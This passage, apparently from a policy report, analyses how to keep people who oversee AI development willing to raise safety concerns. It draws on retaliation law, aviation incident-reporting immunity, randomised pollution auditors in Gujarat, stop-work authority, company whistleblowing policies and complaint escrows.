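A law against retaliation mostly compensates people after the harm is done, and the money can take years to arrive. John Barnett, who raised safety concerns at Boeing, waited nearly four years for federal investigators to finish examining his retaliation claim. He began giving a deposition three years after that and died before it was finished. Wilson and colleagues use his case to argue that whistleblowers should be able to move a claim to federal court after 180 days.

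Compensation may also leave out most of what AI staff stand to lose. Suppose an evaluator's $2 million loss would be $500,000 in pay and $1.5 million in unvested equity, and she thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of winning a lawsuit. As before, the risk of retaliation is 5 per cent and her warning has a 10 per cent chance of success.

| Remedy if she wins | Expected loss from speaking | How much the change must be worth to her |
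|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Double pay, without equity | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Double pay and equity | $20,000 | $200,000 |

Including equity makes a far bigger difference than doubling her pay. The proposed federal act does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues want the act to include it explicitly, and report that courts disagree about whether unvested shares count. The figures still overstate the law's benefit to her, because they leave out legal costs, the wait and the strain of a lawsuit.

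Some penalties are even harder to reverse. An engineer on a work visa may have to leave the country if she loses her job, long before a court decides her case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint is pending. She would qualify once she made a credible showing of retaliation, before winning her case.

People may also obey an agreement that no court would enforce. One AI employee said in a survey that they believed using a government channel would have breached their confidentiality agreement. Making such an agreement unenforceable helps only those who know their rights and are willing to test them. The SEC has a broader rule that forbids companies to impede reports to it in any way, including through contracts. The agency can enforce this rule even if no employee was deterred. Gitau and colleagues want the same kind of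 rule for AI.

The size of the penalty affects how willing companies are to retaliate. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 per cent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer under SB 53. Gitau and colleagues suggest a maximum of 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $5 million for a developer at that threshold. A fine of that size might discourage a manager from dismissing someone, but it would do less to prevent subtler retaliation such as dull assignments.

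## Working arrangements that keep overseers willing to act

Most legal protection helps an overseer only after she has lost something. Employers, regulators and overseers themselves can also arrange the work so that she is more willing to speak up. In the decision rule p × V > r × L, they can raise p (the chance that she changes the outcome) or lower r (the chance of retaliation) and L (what she would lose).

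### Immunity for people who report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into the ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. The crash led to the first American system for reporting dangerous incidents in the air. A pilot who describes her own mistake to the FAA gives evidence to the agency that can fine her or suspend her licence, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure:

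1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report. A strip on the form carries the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
3. NASA deletes everything else that could identify the people involved, and shares what it learns with the FAA, the industry and the public.
4. If the FAA hears of the violation from another source, the sender can use the strip to prove that she reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it does not fine her or suspend her licence.

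The waiver in the last step covers only unintentional violations, and it excludes accidents, crimes and cases that reveal incompetence. The reporter must have filed the report within ten days and have no other recorded violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

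Denmark provides better evidence of how fear affects reporting, because reporting there became more dangerous and then safer. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors, records half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics must now report incidents, and that nobody may prosecute or discipline them over an incident they report within 72 hours. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offence.

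Reports from flight operations then rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003). In 2002 the regulator received 3,617 reports. About 870 of them concerned air traffic control, and many described a type of event that nobody had reported before. The increase lasted, and reports averaged about 3,700 a year until early 2007.

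The 2001 law made reporting compulsory and protected the people who reported at the same time, so the rise in reports does not show how much immunity contributed. The earlier fall is better evidence about fear, because the 1997 change was to who could read the reports. Reports also fell in the Netherlands after prosecutors pursued three controllers over a near miss at Amsterdam's airport in 1998. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them, and controllers' reports still fell by half, according to Moxon in FlightGlobal.

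Danish law also gives people a reason not to leave reporting to others. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller has immunity only if he reports it too. Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, a person who stays silent when someone else reports risks being punished.

Immunity of this kind would help an AI evaluator who realises after a release that she ran a test wrongly, or an operator who accepted a bad output. It would be less help to an evaluator whose manager cut a test short, because she has broken no rule and a regulator cannot waive penalties imposed by her employer. Removing her name may also fail to hide her identity if only four people had access to the model she describes.

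### Just culture

Under a "just culture", an organisation agrees in advance where acceptable behaviour ends. It punishes recklessness, which means consciously taking an obvious and unjustified risk, but not honest error. Aviation safety specialists once spoke instead of a "no-blame culture". In the foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason objects that this earlier idea ignored people who knowingly and repeatedly did dangerous things.

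The substitution test is one way to tell blameless mistakes from culpable ones. Colleagues ask whether someone equally competent and well motivated could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, the person who made it is probably blameless. Reason reports that aviation organisations using such methods judged that only about 10 per cent of the actions that contributed to bad events were culpable.

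The substitution test could not settle OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026, because the test works only once people agree on what happened. But an agreed rule, with examples of permitted and prohibited contact with outside evaluators, would have helped the colleagues who were left unsure what was allowed. Someone other than the employee's own managers would have to apply the rule. Otherwise, an employee who had embarrassed her managers would still depend on their goodwill.

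### Auditors whom companies do not choose

An auditor risks losing a client by reporting the truth. The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. By 2009, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $210), although a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had never taken.

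Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the others to hire and pay their own auditors. For two years, the new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
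- A central fund paid each auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, at the high end of market prices.
- Independent engineers repeated the measurements after a random 20 per cent of visits, usually within about a week.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. The table shows the share of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

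| Who took the reading | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor | 73% | 39% |
| Independent engineers | 19% | 14% |

The reform more than halved the gap between the findings of auditors and independent engineers, but did not close it. Factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected accurate reports to bring penalties. About six months after the last audits, oxygen-depleting pollution in wastewater was about 150 milligrams per litre at plants in the new system, compared with 300 at the other plants. Average soot and dust fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, still above the limit of 150.

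Proper audits and repeat measurements cost about $580 more per plant each year. Duflo and colleagues tentatively valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, based on pollution charges in China and Colombia.

A separate part of the experiment raised government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. In preliminary results, the regulator cited the inspected plants more often but rarely imposed costlier penalties, and their pollution did not fall significantly. Finding more faults may change little if a company expects no serious consequences.

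The researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements together, so nobody knows which mattered most. However, Gujarat's old rules already limited how long an auditor could work for the same plant and threatened to decertify auditors for inaccurate reports, and they had not kept auditors honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body that could revoke AI auditors' accreditation. Judging by Gujarat, that threat will probably achieve little unless the body regularly repeats some of the auditors' work.

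AI audits would be harder to repeat than chimney measurements, because two auditors may disagree about what a strange test result means. A developer may also refuse to show its secrets to an auditor who works for a rival. There are too few large developers for a trial like Gujarat's, but a regulator could randomly assign auditors to particular models or types of test within each company and have a second team repeat a fifth of the audits.

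### The power to stop work

Many construction and oil companies let any worker halt a job that looks dangerous until someone has checked it. This stop-work authority makes workers more likely to act, because they don't have to persuade a manager first. It matters most to people who would otherwise defer.

A right to refuse dangerous work is weaker. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court sided with two maintenance workers who had refused to step onto a wire screen after a colleague fell through it to his death, ruling that their employer could not punish them for a reasonable refusal. But the Court noted that workers who refuse cannot order their employer to remove the hazard, and that they risk discipline if a court later finds their fear unreasonable. An AI evaluator with only this right could decline to sign off a release, but her manager could ask someone else to.

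Even senior safety staff at AI companies may lack the final say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

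No published study appears to have tested stop-work authority at an AI company. Such authority, like an operator's stop button, would achieve little if the company gave people lower performance ratings for using it.

A company can also require developers to show that a model is safe, rather than requiring evaluators to show that it is dangerous. Suppose an evaluator sees a 30 per cent chance that a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks. If she has to show that the danger is more likely than not, the company releases the model. With the same evidence, the company delays the release if the developers have to show that the model is at least 95 per cent likely to be safe.

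The burden of proof also affects whether she speaks. With a 5 per cent risk of losing $2 million and a 10 per cent chance of success, a change had to be worth at least $1 million to her to justify speaking up. If putting the burden on the developers raised her chance of success to 50 per cent, the change would have to be worth only $200,000. In the Columbia case, the burden fell on the worried engineers instead.

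Safety cases, such as those Jasmine Wang worked on at OpenAI, put the burden of proof on the developer. But the developer's employees have to write them, and they may fear the consequences of admitting that the evidence is too weak. This puts pressure on the people who sign the case as well as on those who object to it. Because nobody can prove complete safety, a company has to set a standard that its staff could realistically meet, ideally before it knows the test results.

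### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

Companies can lower r by promising not to retaliate, and raise p by promising to answer. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, is one of the few such policies that outsiders can read in full. It covers contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, so it reaches many more people than California's SB 53. People covered by the policy may go to a government agency without telling OpenAI first. They need only a reasonable belief that something is wrong. The company also counts isolating someone for raising a concern as retaliation.

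OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional breach of its AI safety policies.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | OpenAI aims for two business days | No stated deadline |
| Update | Normally within 30 days | When the review ends |
| What reviewers ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
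| Later check for retaliation | In some cases, after 30 to 45 days | None stated |

OpenAI says a safety review is not a formal investigation. This is somewhat reasonable, since people can honestly disagree about a risk and there may be no rule that settles the matter. But reviewers could find that the right executives had considered a danger and close the case without saying whether the evaluator was right about it. That would do little to reassure an employee who already thinks warnings are futile.

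The policy also leaves the October dismissals unresolved. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure and mishandling restricted data as misconduct, and says retaliation does not include "honest feedback or performance management". The policy names only government bodies as outside authorities. METR is not one, so Tomek Korbak's messages to it would not count as protected outside reports.

### How other companies' policies compare

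The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' policies in July 2026 on 29 features, from anonymous reporting to the right to appeal.

| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 |
| Google | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 |
| Meta | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 |
| Alibaba, Mistral | 0.5 each |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 |

A feature scored zero if the institute found no information about it, so a low score may reflect secrecy, a bad policy, or both. Google and Meta don't publish their full policies, so much of their scores came from their answers to the institute's survey. Anthropic publishes a policy for handling reports that it has broken its safety framework, but it scored zero on deadlines for answering the people who make reports.

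The order of the top three means little. OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes a hotline that lets staff exchange messages with reviewers anonymously. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6, level with Google's.

A company's actions can also weaken a good policy. Meta obtained an order that stops its former director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute considers Meta's policy reasonable but thinks the company undermines it by enforcing her non-disparagement agreement.

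All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems for handling staff concerns work. Each could publish how many concerns staff raised, how long the company took to respond and how many people reported retaliation. The institute also suggests surveying staff anonymously, with a target of at least 70 per cent agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That would be a start, but a company could reach 70 per cent overall while most of its small safety team was afraid to speak up.

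### Internal auditors who report to the board

If an evaluator's warning embarrasses a manager, the manager may not pass it on. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report directly to its board. Banks and listed companies have long used them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could use them too.

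The auditors could examine models, the systems around them, or how the company makes decisions. Testing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and the results are soon out of date. Examining decision-making is cheaper, and the results stay current for longer. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, so that the company can limit who sees its most sensitive information.

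These auditors could look for self-censorship by comparing draft evaluations with final ones, checking whether managers answered each warning, and interviewing people who leave. They would raise p by giving the board a second way to learn of bad news. But they also work for the company, and a founder who dominates the board could ignore them. Annual audits could also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an audit could come after three releases. Their proposal has not been tested at AI companies.

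### Sharing the risk

Overseers can also act together. Colleagues took collective action in two of the six named cases in AIWI's collection. In one, Jack Poulson objected in 2018 to a Google product that he feared would aid authoritarian surveillance, and Google later ended the product. Someone still has to ask the first colleague to sign a joint letter, though.

A complaint escrow avoids this. Each witness deposits a sealed complaint with a trusted third party, who releases the complaints only when enough of them match. The American nonprofit Callisto built such a system to connect survivors of sexual assault who had named the same attacker.

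In the earlier example, ten witnesses saw the same fault and one report was enough. Each expected to lose $100,000 by reporting and to gain $200,000 if anyone did, and there was a 46 per cent chance that nobody spoke. Now suppose an escrow releases complaints once three people have filed. Filing costs nothing unless that happens. A witness's own complaint makes the difference only if exactly two of the other nine have filed, but she bears the risk whenever two or more have. In equilibrium the expected gain and loss from filing are equal, which gives these results:

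| Arrangement | Expected loss per reporter | Expected gain per witness | Chance that no warning gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report is enough | $100,000 | $200,000 | 46% |
| Escrow; joint reports are no safer or more persuasive | $100,000 | $200,000 | 63% |
| Escrow; joint reports are safer | $40,000 | $200,000 | 20% |
| Escrow; joint reports are safer and more persuasive | $40,000 | $600,000 | 5% |

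The last row uses the 2 per cent risk of retaliation and 30 per cent chance of success given earlier for a jointly signed letter. An escrow therefore helps only if acting together lowers the risk of retaliation or raises the chance of success. Otherwise it makes silence more likely, because three people have to act instead of one.

An escrow could also hold back a warning indefinitely if only one person can give it. A depositor should be able to release her complaint alone, or set a date after which the escrow returns it so that she can try another route. The third party would need enough technical knowledge to recognise when two complaints concern the same fault, and enough security to keep the company from finding out who had filed. If staff doubted that security, they would see filing as a risk. No AI company appears to have tried an escrow.

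Advice services help people who don't know whether their concern is sound. AIWI runs one called Third Opinion, where insiders can clarify a concern anonymously. AIWI also refers people to free lawyers. Many company staff in its survey doubted their own judgement of risks, so there may be demand for this advice. A good adviser might tell someone that her worry is mistaken and spare her a needless risk.

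AIWI also points people to organisations that offer legal defence grants. A grant lowers L, the overseer's loss if she faces retaliation, though not by much if most of that loss is equity. At a 5 per cent risk of retaliation, a grant that paid $200,000 in legal fees would cut her expected loss by $10,000. The grant matters more to someone who could not otherwise afford to sue, because without it she may recover nothing. AIWI's case collection includes no figures on how many people have used these services or how they fared.

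### The cost of too much protection

Protected overseers might report trivial faults, leak secrets or block useful work without facing consequences. More reports also mean more false alarms. If better protection raised a company's warnings from 20 to 100 a year, and the sound ones from 10 to 20, reviewers would learn of ten more faults but handle 70 more false alarms. If each false alarm took two days to check, that would be 140 extra days of work, or 14 for each additional fault. That much work would be worthwhile to find a dangerous capability, but not to find a spelling mistake in a safety document.

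To handle the extra reports, investigators at Denmark's air traffic service assess every one but fully investigate only the most serious, such as those of two aircraft coming too close, and they finish within ten weeks. Gujarat's reform discouraged exaggeration by paying auditors for accuracy instead of for the number of faults they found.

Leaks are easier to limit because a company can protect a report made to one recipient without protecting the same report made to anyone else. OpenAI (2026) still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. A ban on giving attackers useful information is reasonable. But a company that closes its confidential channels, or ignores the reports it receives through them, gives frustrated staff more reason to go to the press.

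The objection is strongest against stop-work authority. Suppose delaying a release by a week costs a developer $5 million but would prevent $500 million of harm if the model is dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. An evaluator who loses nothing from a delay might stop the release at 0.1 per cent, while one who fears for her job might not stop it even at 50 per cent. A company could let any evaluator stop a release for three days and require an independent reviewer to approve anything longer, so that one evaluator's honest mistake would delay the release by only three days.

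Someone who knowingly invents a fault should still face punishment, and someone who repeatedly stops work for poor reasons may need training or a different job. Danish employers can retrain air traffic controllers or remove them from duty after a report, as long as the aim is not to punish them. At an AI company, a manager could abuse this exception to move an inconvenient evaluator to dull work. It would be safer if people outside the evaluator's chain of command made that decision.

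### Which arrangements have evidence behind them

Only the auditor reform has been tested in a randomised trial, and that trial concerned pollution. The other effects in the table are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Self-censorship | Quiet exit | Deference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting with immunity | Helps people admit mistakes | Little effect | Helps operators report outputs they wrongly accepted | Tested in Danish aviation, without a control group |
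| Just culture | Helps if staff know where the line is | May help | Reduces fear of blame for an honest override | Used in aviation; untested in AI |
| Randomly assigned, centrally paid auditors | Reduces false or softened reports | Little effect | Little effect | Tested in a randomised trial in Gujarat |
| Stop-work authority | May help | May help | Helps if using it carries no penalty | Used in other industries; untested in AI |
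| Developer must prove safety | Helps people with early or weak evidence | May help | Helps staff question a release | Used in aircraft certification; untested as a remedy for silence |
| Company policy on concerns | Helps if staff trust it | May help | Little effect | In use; no AI company publishes results |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | May expose softened findings | Helps if auditors interview leavers | May help | Proposed for AI |
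| Joint letters | Help with shared, general concerns | May help | Little effect | In use; effect unmeasured |
| Advice services and legal defence funds | Help people unsure of their judgement or short of money | May help | Little effect | In use; no results found |
| Complaint escrow | Helps if joint reports are safer or more persuasive | May help | Little effect | Proposed for AI |
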